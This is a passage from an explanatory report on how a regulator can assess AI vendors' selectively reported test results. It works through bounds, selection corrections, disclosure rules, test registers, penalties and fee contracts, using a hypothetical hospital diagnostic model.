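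Hospitals that run outside tests are also a selected group, because the tests require researchers and well-kept records. The University of Michigan supplied two of the 11 results on Epic's first sepsis model and took part in the test of the second version. If only Michigan and Oregon had tested the second version, the average AUC would have been about 0.84 instead of 0.87. Outside tests can therefore understate how well a product works in ordinary hospitals, just as vendors' tests can overstate it.

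Publication bias, on the other hand, may make the sepsis model look better than it is. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results or to report an AUC for them. They also excluded papers that gave no AUC. The Houston study, in which the model caught only 14.7% of cases in time, reported no AUC and is not among the 22 they included.

Some claims are hard to retest because outsiders cannot easily find out what the vendor claimed. For example, only people with institutional access can read the Epic documents that Patel and colleagues cite. Outsiders may also never test a product with a dozen customers, and are more likely to test a widely used one because many hospitals already have the software and the records to do so.

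Even popular products can go years without an outside test. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the earliest of the three studies in the meta-analysis appeared in 2021. The second version had been out for four years, and hundreds of hospitals were using it, by the time of the test in four health systems. A regulator that has to decide before a product goes on sale will usually have only the vendor's numbers.

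## What can a regulator conclude from the reported numbers alone?

Suppose the vendor in the hospital example reports an average accuracy of 87.3% across its five hospitals, with 84.5% in the weakest, and that it tested enough patients to make chance error negligible. A regulator can conclude very little about the other 15 hospitals from these numbers alone. To conclude more, it has to make assumptions about those hospitals or about how the vendor chose the five, and its conclusion depends heavily on which assumptions it makes.

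### Assuming nothing

The five reported hospitals make up a quarter of the deployment mix. If the model were wrong about every patient in the other 15, its average accuracy across all 20 would be

(5 × 87.3 + 15 × 0) / 20 = 21.8%

If it were right about every patient there, the average would be

(5 × 87.3 + 15 × 100) / 20 = 96.8%

The limits are 75 points apart because the vendor left out 75% of the hospitals. If it had reported 15 of the 20 hospitals, the limits would be 25 points apart. Testing more patients in the same five hospitals would not narrow the gap.

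The lower limit on accuracy is of little practical use, because nobody expects a diagnostic model to misdiagnose every patient in the other 15 hospitals. The upper limit is more helpful. The model misdiagnosed 12.7% of patients in five of the 20 hospitals, so its error rate across all 20 must be at least 3.2%, which puts its accuracy at 96.8% or lower. If the vendor advertised 98% accuracy across its customers, the reported results would disprove that claim, however the vendor had chosen the five hospitals.

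Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) apply the same reasoning to content moderation in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. In their hypothetical example, a platform removes a million posts, aims to be wrong about no more than 3% of them, and later reverses 47,000 removals (4.7%) on appeal. People who appeal are not typical users, so 4.7% is a poor estimate of the share of wrong removals. But it is a valid minimum however unrepresentative they are, because mistakes that nobody appealed can only add to it. The platform has therefore missed its target.

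The argument assumes that the reversals were deserved, and its conclusion would fail if more than 36.2% of them were not. Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing this kind of threshold, which lets readers judge whether that many undeserved reversals is plausible.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each one changes the limits. A regulator might start by assuming that the model is right at least half the time in every hospital, which raises the lower limit to 59.3%.

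If the regulator knows that the vendor published its five best results, the upper limit falls instead. No other hospital can then have an accuracy above 84.5%, so the average is at most

(5 × 87.3 + 15 × 84.5) / 20 = 85.2%

This is enough to rule out 87.3% as the average for all 20 hospitals, without any assumption about how accuracy varies between them.

An assumption about that variation does much more for the lower limit. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) gives an identity for the gap between the average of a selected group and the average of the whole population. With R for the reported average and D for the average across all hospitals, it is

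R − D = c × s × √((N − n) / n)

Here N is the number of hospitals, n is the number the vendor reported, s is the standard deviation of accuracy across all N, and c is the correlation between a hospital's accuracy and whether the vendor reported it. If the reported hospitals are chosen by lottery, c is zero on average. If accuracies follow a bell curve and the vendor reports the best five of 20, c is about 0.7. Because c cannot exceed 1, if s is 6 points, the gap is at most 6 × √3 = 10.4 points and the true average is at least 76.9%. This bound holds for any selection rule and any pattern of accuracies.

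| What the regulator assumes | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy is at least 50% in every hospital | 59.3% | 96.8% |
| The vendor published its five best results | 21.8% | 85.2% |
| The standard deviation across hospitals is at most 6 points | 76.9% | 96.8% |
| Both of the last two | 76.9% | 85.2% |

The regulator needs a source other than the vendor's report for the standard deviation. The best five of 20 results typically have a standard deviation of less than 3 points, and a regulator that used that figure would set its lower limit too high. If the true standard deviation were 10 points, the lower limit would be 70.0%.

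### What descriptions of the hospitals add

Even if the vendor also describes its test hospitals, a regulator may not be able to use their traits to predict results at other hospitals. Boyarsky and colleagues show why such predictions can fail even when the regulator knows every reported result exactly.

For example, suppose the model is 8 points less accurate in a hospital with old scanners and elderly patients than in one with new scanners and younger patients. The regulator wants to predict its accuracy in a hospital with old scanners and younger patients. If the effects of scanners and age add up, they total 8 points. But old scanners might lower accuracy by all 8 points, by none, or by 20 while elderly patients raise it by 12, so the reported difference doesn't narrow down the prediction.

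Assumptions narrow the range of possible accuracies. If neither old scanners nor elderly patients make the task easier, accuracy in the new hospital will be between 0 and 8 points below that of the hospital with new scanners. If we also assume that neither lowers accuracy by more than 6 points, the gap will be between 2 and 6 points. Assuming that neither lowers accuracy by more than 3 points would contradict the data, since two effects of that size can't add up to 8.

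Real sites differ in many ways. Boyarsky and colleagues used trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect of such loans in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, but the model had nine terms for traits such as interest rates and loan size. Studying more households in each country would have made the five comparisons more precise without adding a sixth. The hospital vendor's five results allow four comparisons, so a regulator cannot separate the effects of more than four traits without further assumptions.

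### When the number of hospitals is unknown

The limits so far assume the regulator knows there are 20 hospitals. If it doesn't know the total, it has no useful lower limit on the average. With no other assumptions, the average could be as low as 8.7% for 50 hospitals and 4.4% for 100. Assuming a standard deviation of at most 6 points raises those limits to 69.3% and 61.1%, though this assumption helps less as the number of hospitals grows.

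The upper limit on the average hardly changes with the number of hospitals. If the vendor published its five best results, the average is at most 85.2% for 20 hospitals and 84.8% for 50, and the limit approaches 84.5% as the number rises. A regulator can therefore show that a claimed average is too high without knowing how many hospitals there are, but it can't show that the product is good.

### Undoing the selection

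A regulator can replace these wide limits with an estimate if it knows how the vendor chose the hospitals, how many it chose from, and how much accuracy varies between them. If accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, publishing the best five of 20 adds 7.3 points on average, so the estimate is

87.3 − 7.3 = 80.0%

If the hospitals had been picked at random, the same five results would support an estimate of 87.3%. The estimate also changes considerably if the regulator is wrong about the number of candidates or the standard deviation.

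| Hospitals the vendor chose from | Standard deviation of 3 points | 6 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 12 | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| 20 | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 82% | 77% | 72% |

The spread of the reported results gives a regulator some evidence about how the vendor chose the hospitals. If the standard deviation across hospitals is 6 points, five randomly chosen hospitals will have a range of about 14 points on average. The best five of 20 typically have a range of about 7 points, and five random hospitals would be that close together only about 7% of the time. A regulator that sees results this similar should suspect selection, although a product that works equally well everywhere would also produce them.

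If the regulator knows that these are the best five of 20 but not how much hospitals vary, it can estimate the variation too. When 20 values are drawn from a bell curve, the mean of the best five is, on average, 0.47 standard deviations above the lowest of the five. In the vendor's report the difference is 2.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 6. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five numbers. The error in the corrected average would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, compared with 1.3 if the regulator had known the variation from another source.

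### When selected results are more informative

An estimate of the true average from five hospitals picked by lottery would have an error with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.3 points for a correctly adjusted estimate from the best five. The vendor's favourable selection therefore lets the regulator estimate the average more precisely than a lottery would.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when this happens. In the simplest version of its model, each result is the product's unknown quality plus random noise. Someone who wants a favourable decision sees k results and submits the highest n. The decision-maker knows k and the distribution of the noise, so it expects the submitted results to be high and allows for this. The paper compares the decision-maker's decisions with those it would make from n results chosen at random.

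With normally distributed noise, the selected results lead to better decisions, and the advantage grows as k increases. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, they lead to worse decisions. Selection makes no difference with Gumbel noise, which lies between the two.

The reason is how much the highest results vary. A bell curve has few extreme values, so the best of 20 draws is fairly predictable. If single draws have a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of 20 has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. An exponential distribution with the same 6-point standard deviation occasionally produces a very high value, so the best of 20 is less predictable than a single draw, with a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. Selection therefore harms the regulator if a few hospitals have exceptionally good results that reveal little about the product.

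This finding compares five selected results with five random ones. A regulator that saw all 20 would know the average, so the finding does not mean that regulators should let vendors hide results. The finding also depends on conditions that a vendor's report rarely meets.

The regulator has to know k, for example. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about k does no serious harm, but more tends to make the decision-maker worse off. A decision-maker that doesn't suspect selection can be badly misled, and ends up approving every product as k grows without limit.

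The selection rule also matters. Suppose the vendor publishes every result above a fixed cut-off instead of its best five. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normal noise, a result that has passed a cut-off is less informative than a random one. If the cut-off is 84%, a model with a true average of 80% will publish results that average about 87.6%, and a model with a true average of 76% will publish results that average about 86.8%. The published averages differ by less than a point, but they would have differed by the full four points if both vendors had published their best five of 20. The number of hospitals that passed would also help to distinguish the two models, but only if the regulator knew how many the vendor had tested.

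Another assumption of the model is that a better product raises every result by the same amount. This can't hold near 100%, because good and excellent products will both have a few nearly perfect results.

### Predicting the next hospital

A hospital considering the product cares more about its own result than about the average. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to forecast performance in a new environment without assuming a bell curve or a known standard deviation.

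Their basic method assumes that the environments are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and a new one is like a random draw from the same pool. Suppose a lottery picked the five test hospitals and then a sixth. Each of the six is equally likely to be the one where the model does worst, so the chance that it is the new one is one in six. With a probability of at least 5/6, or 83%, the model will do at least as well in the new hospital as in the weakest reported one. For n reported hospitals, the probability is at least

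n / (n + 1)

With 20 hospitals, it is 95%.

Andrews and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers models still to be trained. A researcher has data from n environments, trains on r of them and tests on another, and repeats this for every possible combination. Let q be a value that at least a share τ of the resulting errors do not exceed. The error in a new environment will be no greater than q with a probability of at least

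τ × (n − r) / (n + 1)

Adding the new environment to the researcher's n would give n + 1 to choose from. Of all the combinations of r training environments and one test environment, the fraction (n − r) / (n + 1) leaves the new one out. The researcher has seen errors only for those combinations.

The hospital vendor has already trained its model without using any of the n hospitals, so r is zero. As τ approaches 1, q becomes the largest error observed, and the formula gives n / (n + 1) again.

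The 83% is how often the forecast would succeed if someone repeated the whole process many times, each time drawing five hospitals and then another one. It is not the share of the remaining hospitals that will reach 84.5%. If the vendor has reported its five best results, none of the other 15 hospitals will exceed 84.5%.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as an environment. If the five hospitals belong to one network with shared equipment and procedures, and the next customer belongs to a different network, it may be more accurate to count the five as one environment, which lowers the guarantee from 83% to 50%.

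Differences in hospital size can also be a problem. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), which covers forecasting for new groups, explicitly assumes that the amount of data from a group carries no information about what the data are like. This would be false if large hospitals supplied more patients and also had better scanners.

Andrews and colleagues applied their method to 44 groups of people from 14 papers in experimental economics. The task was to predict how much guaranteed money a person would consider as good as a given gamble. When training and test data came from the same group, two machine-learning methods predicted slightly better than standard economic models in most groups.

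The result changed when the researchers trained the methods on one group and tested them on another. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the new group. The 81% forecast interval for this ratio ran from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, and from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. The random forest was therefore much more likely to do very badly in a new group, although it had done slightly better on familiar data.

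### Biased recruitment

Vendors rarely choose test hospitals at random. Andrews and colleagues cite the Opower trials, where the early sites differed from the later ones, as a case where their basic assumption fails. They therefore extend the result to tested and new environments that come from different pools, provided the pools don't differ too much.

They express the difference as a selection ratio, Γ. For every kind of hospital, its chance of appearing in deployment divided by its chance of appearing in the tests must lie between 1/Γ and Γ. Suppose half of the vendor's customers have old scanners, but only a quarter of the hospitals it recruits for testing do. The ratio is 2 for hospitals with old scanners and 2/3 for the others, so Γ is 2.

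For a model that the vendor has already trained, the guarantee follows from a short calculation. Take the n tested hospitals and the new one together, and suppose that nobody has told us which is new. The probability that a particular hospital is the new one is its ratio divided by the sum of all n + 1 ratios. For the weakest hospital, this probability is highest when its own ratio is Γ and all the others are 1/Γ:

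Γ / (Γ + n/Γ) = Γ² / (n + Γ²)

In every other case, the model does at least as well in the new hospital as in the weakest reported one, so the guarantee is

n / (n + Γ²)

The general formula of Andrews and colleagues, τ × (n − r) / (n + Γ²), gives the same answer when r is zero and τ approaches 1.

| Reported hospitals | No selection (Γ = 1) | Γ = 2 | Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 56% | 36% |
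| 20 | 95% | 83% | 69% |

The number of hospitals needed grows with the square of Γ, so even moderate selection raises it sharply. A 90% guarantee requires nine hospitals without selection but 81 when Γ = 3.

These are worst-case figures, and the true probability is often higher. In the scanner example, suppose the model does worse in every hospital with old scanners than in any hospital with new ones. The chance that it does at least as well in another hospital as in the weakest of the five recruited is then about 71%. The guarantee is only 56% because it also has to hold for less favourable patterns.

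The regulator cannot calculate Γ from the reported results. It could choose a value based on what it knows about the vendor's customers and test sites, or, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, find the value at which the conclusion would fail. The guarantee drops below 50% once Γ exceeds 2.2 with five hospitals, or 4.5 with 20. The regulator can then ask whether selection that strong is plausible.

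A regulator that only needs to compare two products tested in the same hospitals may not have to choose a value for Γ. Andrews and colleagues found, for example, that for every Γ, the worst-case error of cumulative prospect theory was no higher than that of the random forest.

### Selection before and after the results

The guarantee with Γ covers a common kind of bias. Sites usually take part in large trials voluntarily, and many decline (*Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, 2022). If the vendor chooses its hospitals before seeing any results, and every kind of customer has a reasonable chance of inclusion, some moderate value of Γ will describe the bias.

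Good planning can keep that value low. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* describes sorting the possible sites into groups with similar traits and, when a site declines, replacing it with another from its group. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) offers a way to choose sites that protects against particular threats, if the planners name those threats beforehand and have data on the relevant traits.

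However, no finite Γ applies if some kind of hospital has no chance of being included in the tests. If a vendor tests only in hospitals with digital records but also sells to hospitals with paper records, there is no guarantee for the hospitals with paper records.

The same problem arises when a vendor drops bad results after seeing them. If it discards every result below 84%, hospitals with lower accuracy cannot appear in the report but are still among the customers, so the ratio for them is infinite. If it instead publishes the best five of 20 results, a hospital's chance of being included shrinks as the model does worse there, and the ratio grows without limit. In both cases, the guarantee does not apply, even if the regulator allows for selection by setting Γ at 3 or 10.

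A different guarantee survives if the regulator knows how many hospitals the vendor tested. Suppose it tested N exchangeable hospitals and published n of the results, choosing them however it liked. At worst, it published the best n, so the weakest published result is no better than the nth best of all N. A new hospital is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1. The chance that the model does at least as well there as in the weakest published hospital is therefore at least

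n / (N + 1)

If the vendor reports the best five of 20 hospitals, the guarantee is 5/21, or 24%. A regulator that believed the five were a random draw would have calculated 83%. If the vendor dropped only the five worst of its 20 results, the guarantee would be 15/21, or 71%. If the vendor doesn't disclose how many hospitals it tested in, the regulator has no guarantee above zero, because the number could be arbitrarily large.

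## Can disclosure rules and penalties make the vendor's choice of tests honest?

A regulator can require vendors to register every test before they run it, which makes bad results harder to hide. It can also fine a vendor whose description of its customers turns out to be wrong, or set fees that are worth paying only for a vendor with a good product. Each method needs some information that doesn't come from the vendor.

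### Why silence can give a vendor away

If buyers are sceptical enough, a vendor may have to publish its bad results even when no rule requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes of apples. If a seller who can't lie labels a box "at least six apples", buyers can conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the box has no label, they can conclude it is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but can't misreport them.

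For an AI vendor, the argument needs four premises:

1. The vendor can't lie. It may publish a true result or keep quiet, and the regulator can check whatever it publishes.
2. Publishing costs the vendor nothing.
3. The regulator knows that the vendor has the results.
4. The vendor wants the regulator to think as well of its product as possible, and the regulator takes this into account.

Suppose three vendors have each tested their product in all 20 hospitals. The true averages are 86%, 80% and 74%, and the regulator knows these figures but not which vendor has which. If all three kept quiet, the regulator would estimate 80% for each, so the vendor with 86% would do better by publishing. The regulator would then estimate 77% for each of the other two, so the vendor with 80% would publish too. The regulator would then know that the remaining vendor has 74%, so that vendor gains nothing by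 keeping quiet. The same reasoning works for any number of vendors, because the best of those that keep quiet can always gain by publishing.

Most disclosure rules and penalties depend on the regulator knowing that the vendor's test results exist. Milgrom notes that the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and leaves open what happens when nobody can verify how much data the seller has.

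Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's results. The seller then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a disclosure form has space for results from only five hospitals, the vendor would therefore probably report its best five.

### When the vendor may not have tested

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would not affect their company's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information. As Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager with bad news can then appear to have no news.

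Suppose that a vendor has tested its product with probability t, and that one that hasn't tested cannot prove it. True averages of 86%, 80% and 74% are equally likely. A vendor that knows it has 86% or 80% still publishes, but one that knows it has 74% keeps quiet. The regulator's best estimate for a silent vendor is

(74 × t/3 + 80 × (1 − t)) / (t/3 + 1 − t)

| Chance that the vendor has tested | Estimate for a silent vendor | Weak vendor's gain from silence (points) |
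|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 75.5% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 78.0% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 79.3% | 5.3 |

The regulator underrates products from vendors that really haven't tested. When the chance that a vendor has tested is 60%, the regulator rates these products at 78%, although they average 80%.

Smith shows that when quality varies continuously, vendors hide every result below a cut-off. This cut-off is always lower than the average, and it rises as it becomes more likely that a vendor has no results. If vendors' true averages followed a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and half the vendors had tested, the cut-off would be about 78.3%, and the vendors that had tested would hide 39% of their results. If nine in ten had tested, they would still hide 18%.

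Vendors may also hide results if publishing hurts them. If it hurt a vendor as much as losing 4 points in the regulator's estimate, the vendors with 80% and 74% could both keep quiet. The regulator would rate each at 77%, their average, while the better one would get the equivalent of only 76% by publishing.

Real companies seem to be more candid than these models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study that found managers forecasting bad earnings more often than the models can explain, and suggests that the managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for openness. A vendor that hopes to sell to the same hospitals for years may have similar reasons to be candid. But silence about AI test sites is too common for a regulator to treat it as an admission, since most public summaries of FDA-cleared AI devices don't give the number of sites.

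### A register of tests

Requiring vendors to register every test before they run it would help more than requiring a longer report on the same five hospitals. The longer report still wouldn't show whether the vendor had tested in any others. With a register, the regulator knows which results ought to exist, and a vendor with a missing result can't pretend that it never planned the test.

Suppose the vendor registers tests in 12 hospitals (N) and publishes five results (n). If the hospitals are exchangeable, the chance that the model does at least as well in a new hospital as in the weakest published one is at least n / (N + 1), which is 5/13, or 38%. Without the register, the regulator wouldn't know N and would have no guarantee. If the vendor published all 12 results, the minimum chance would be 92%, although the weakest result would probably be lower.

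Each entry should name the hospital, the dates, the number of patients, the scoring method and the exact version of the model. If the vendor could change any of these afterwards, it could still produce several results and pick one.

Some registered tests will produce no result for innocent reasons, such as a hospital pulling out, and this brings back part of the ambiguity Dye described. If one result in ten went missing this way, a weak vendor in the three-type example would gain 1.5 points by staying silent. The regulator could reduce this gain by asking the hospital why the test stopped.

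A rule could also require vendors to publish all of their registered results or none. Anne Beyer, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, points out that managers who are allowed to tell half-truths can hide bad news by publishing nothing or by publishing only the good part. Banning half-truths removes the second option. Honest vendors would probably benefit too, since buyers have reason to distrust even a complete report when partial ones are allowed.

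A vendor could still try its model in a hospital and register the test only if the results looked good. Only the hospital's own count of attempts would reveal this. A register also doesn't stop a vendor from planning tests only in easy hospitals. The register would prevent the 7.3 points of inflation that comes from testing in 20 hospitals and publishing the best five, but not the 3.6 points that comes from choosing five hospitals by a trait that correlates with accuracy at 0.5.

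Software can check for missing results. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a system that does this for tests of AI agents. The tester signs a list of all planned runs, and every run then produces a signed record linked to the previous one. In a trial with 30 simulated hotel sales, the complete set of records passed. When the researchers withheld the last record, the verdict changed to "inconclusive coverage", even though the other 29 were intact. Keeping the records added 0.021% to the time the AI model needed. The trial used one small model, and a single operator held all the signing keys, so it did not test whether the system could withstand collusion between a vendor and a testing company.

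### What a signed result can show

A regulator needs to distinguish honest computation from an honest choice of tests. The computation is honest if the vendor obtained the score as it describes. The choice is honest if the tests fairly represent the settings in which customers will use the product.

Cryptography can help verify individual results. A digital signature shows who issued a result and that nobody has altered it since. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced the stated score on particular data, without revealing the model or the patients' records. But a vendor could publish its best five results out of 20 with a valid signature and proof for each, and the average would be as inflated as it would be without them. Zhu and Chang acknowledge the same limit in their own system, since whoever signs the list of planned runs can choose a biased set, and the system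 can't detect runs left off the list.

Signed results can still confirm that the vendor tested the same version in every hospital. It is harder to check which version customers receive. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and finds that 15 can draw on technology already in commercial production. That finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates. An uncooperative company could tamper with the verification system or lie about which model it is running, and Ansari found no method adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

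Only the people who chose the tests can explain why they chose them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist for reports on AI evaluations. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators would also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

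Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading AI systems and found that only three covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts. Seven specified what access and resources the evaluators had, and none stated what changes would make its results out of date.

The hospital vendor could use an audit card to explain why it picked its five hospitals, and the regulator could compare the explanation with the register. The card alone would be weak evidence because, as Staufer and colleagues admit, outsiders may struggle to verify what it says.

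### A penalty for declaring the wrong mix

A regulator could let the vendor describe its own customers and make it pay if the description was wrong. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) works out such a scheme. The vendor divides its deployments into contexts, such as hospitals with old scanners, and declares the share of each. An auditor then tests the product on cases drawn in those proportions, and the vendor gets a certificate if the failure rate is low enough. This tempts the vendor to exaggerate the share of easy contexts, so the regulator later compares the declaration with real use and charges a penalty if they don't match.

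The penalty uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true beliefs. deVadoss uses the quadratic score, where lower is better. For each real case, it is

S = Σⱼ (declared share of context j − xⱼ)²

where xⱼ is 1 if the case came from context j and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all contexts.

Suppose half of the real cases come from hospitals with new scanners and half from hospitals with old ones, but the vendor declares 80% and 20%. A case from a hospital with new scanners scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and one from a hospital with old scanners scores 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The average is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for an honest declaration. The difference of 0.18 is the sum of the squared errors in the declared shares, 0.3² + 0.3².

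The regulator multiplies the average score by a penalty weight, λ. Even an honest vendor would pay 0.5λ in this example, which could easily be more than the certificate is worth. The regulator could fix this by refunding whatever a perfectly accurate declaration would have cost. The refund would not weaken the incentive to be honest, because it depends on real use, not on the declaration.

Let V be the value of the certificate to the vendor. Lying can't gain the vendor more than V, so it won't tell a lie that adds more than V to the expected penalty. deVadoss uses this to limit how far the failure rate in real use can exceed the rate under the declared mix:

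½ × (p_max − p_min) × √(C × V / λ)

C is the number of contexts, and p_max and p_min are the product's failure rates in its worst and best contexts. V and λ are in the same units, such as dollars. With four contexts, a 20-point difference between the best and worst, and V/λ = 0.01, the hidden excess failure is at most

½ × 0.20 × √(4 × 0.01) = 0.02, or 2 points

Halving this limit requires a penalty weight four times as large. The limit also rises with the number of contexts. If each of the 20 hospitals counted as a context and their failure rates ranged from 9% to 31%, the limit would be 4.9 points for the same λ. Lowering it to 2 points would take a λ of about 600 times V. Broader contexts give a lower limit, but each would contain both easy and difficult hospitals, so the auditor, not the vendor, would have to choose the hospitals within each one.

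No finite penalty makes complete honesty the vendor's best choice if a small change to the declared mix would improve its chance of certification. For small lies, the benefit is proportional to the size of the lie, but the penalty is proportional to its square. A lie a tenth as large brings a tenth of the benefit for a hundredth of the penalty, so the benefit of a small enough lie always exceeds the penalty. deVadoss suggests setting the penalty weight, λ, according to how much hidden failure the regulator will tolerate.

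deVadoss also simulated 500 products, each with eight contexts, and calculated the most profitable declaration for each vendor. A product was supposed to fail in less than 5% of cases.

| λ / V | Products for which honesty paid best | Chance that a product above the failure limit gets a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
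| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

With honest declarations, the chance in the last column would also be about 0.2%. A penalty weight of ten times V therefore removed nearly all of the harm, even though some vendors still lied a little. But all of this evidence is synthetic, and the simulated vendors could lie only by shifting weight towards contexts that already met the standard. A real vendor could declare any mix.

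The scheme would also penalise an honest vendor whose customers changed after it filed its declaration. Both the scheme and deVadoss's proposal to draw the audit itself from live cases can work only if the regulator can observe real use.

### Fees that deter weak products

A regulator can also try to discourage vendors from submitting weak products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows why an ordinary pass mark may not do this. In its example, a trial costs a drug company $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. A company that knowingly submits an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. Effective drugs pass 80% of the time, so if companies submitted 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs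 would be ineffective.

Bates and colleagues propose a "statistical contract". The regulator offers a menu of licences, each of which specifies how much the vendor may earn for every possible test result. The vendor picks one, pays the cost of the trial, C, and receives whatever licence its result earns. For every product that falls short of the standard, the menu must satisfy

E[f(Z)] ≤ C

where Z is the test result, f(Z) is the most the vendor may earn with that result, and E is the average over all the results the product might get. A vendor that knows its product is bad then can't expect to profit by applying. Dividing f by C gives what statisticians call an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. Bates and colleagues prove that contracts meeting this condition, and only those, give the best worst-case outcome to a regulator that doesn't know how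 many products are bad.

Suppose the hospital vendor pays $2 million for testing, including the regulator's fee, and approval is worth $50 million. To keep the vendor from profiting on average by submitting a bad product, the product's chance of passing must be no more than 4%. Suppose also that a bad product is one with a true average of 76% or less, and that a lottery chooses five of the 20 hospitals, with enough patients to make chance error negligible. With a pass mark of 80%, a product with an average of 76% passes about 4.7% of the time, so applying brings in an average of $2.3 million, slightly more than it costs. With a pass mark of 81%, the product passes about 1.8% of the time, and applying loses money on average.

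The deterrent fails if the vendor is allowed to test in all 20 hospitals and submit only the best five results. For a product with a true average of 76%, the submitted results would then average about 83.3% and pass the 81% mark more than nine times in ten. The vendor could expect to earn at least $45 million, so it would apply even if testing in 20 hospitals cost four times as much. To set a fee or pass mark that deters vendors from submitting bad products, the regulator has to know how the vendor chose its results.

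The right fee also depends on how profitable the product is. Bates and colleagues apply their condition to simplified versions of US drug approval, assuming that trials cost $50 million. If approval required two successful trials, a company would lose $44 million on average by submitting an ineffective drug that would earn $10 billion if approved. If one success in two trials were enough, the company would gain $444 million on average.

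A vendor might also keep testing and stop as soon as its results looked good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the method to cover this. It uses a running measure of evidence which, for a bad product, has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a, no matter when the vendor stops. This lets a regulator grant approval in stages. If entry costs the vendor $2 million, the regulator could offer a licence worth $10 million when the evidence reaches 10 and a further $50 million when it reaches 50. A vendor with a bad product would earn at most 10/10 + 50/50 = $2 million on average, which only covers the cost of entry.

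A stricter contract can also keep out good products. Bates and colleagues note that risk-averse vendors may not apply even if their product meets the standard. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models this kind of trade-off with a regulator who knows that vendors choose whether to apply and sets a threshold to balance wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections.

Bates and colleagues assume that vendors know how good their products are. A vendor that sincerely believes its five hospitals are typical will pay the fee and apply, and the contract will reveal its mistake only if the tests include hospitals where the product does badly.

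## How can a regulator check the claim with data from deployment?

A regulator that can get data from the hospitals using a product no longer depends on the vendor's choice of tests. In the hospital example, if the vendor claims 87% accuracy and the true figure is 80%, about 160 cases with confirmed diagnoses will usually be enough to show that the claim is too high, provided the cases are drawn at random from all 20 hospitals. Cases without confirmed diagnoses are much cheaper to collect and can show where to look for problems, but they can't replace a sample with confirmed diagnoses.

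### How many cases, from how many hospitals

Let p₀ be the claimed accuracy of 87% and p₁ the true accuracy of 80%. The regulator wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the accuracy is really p₁. The number of independent cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 162

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances, in standard deviations, from the centre of a bell curve that leave 5% and 20% of its area in one tail. With 162 cases, the regulator would reject the claim if the product got fewer than about 83% of them right. Smaller exaggerations take far more cases to detect, about 1,800 if the true accuracy were 85%.

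The formula assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the whole deployment mix, so it doesn't apply to 162 patients from one hospital. If the average across all hospitals really were 87%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, a regulator that took all its cases from one random hospital would wrongly reject the claim about 25% of the time instead of 5%. If the average were 80%, it would miss the exaggeration about 35% of the time instead of 20%.

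The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated average, has one part for hospitals and one for patients:

√(s²/H × (N − H)/(N − 1) + v²/n)

Here s is the standard deviation across hospitals (6 points), H is the number of hospitals in the sample, N is the number of hospitals that use the product (20), and n is the total number of cases. v is the standard deviation of a single case's score (about 40 points), where a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0.

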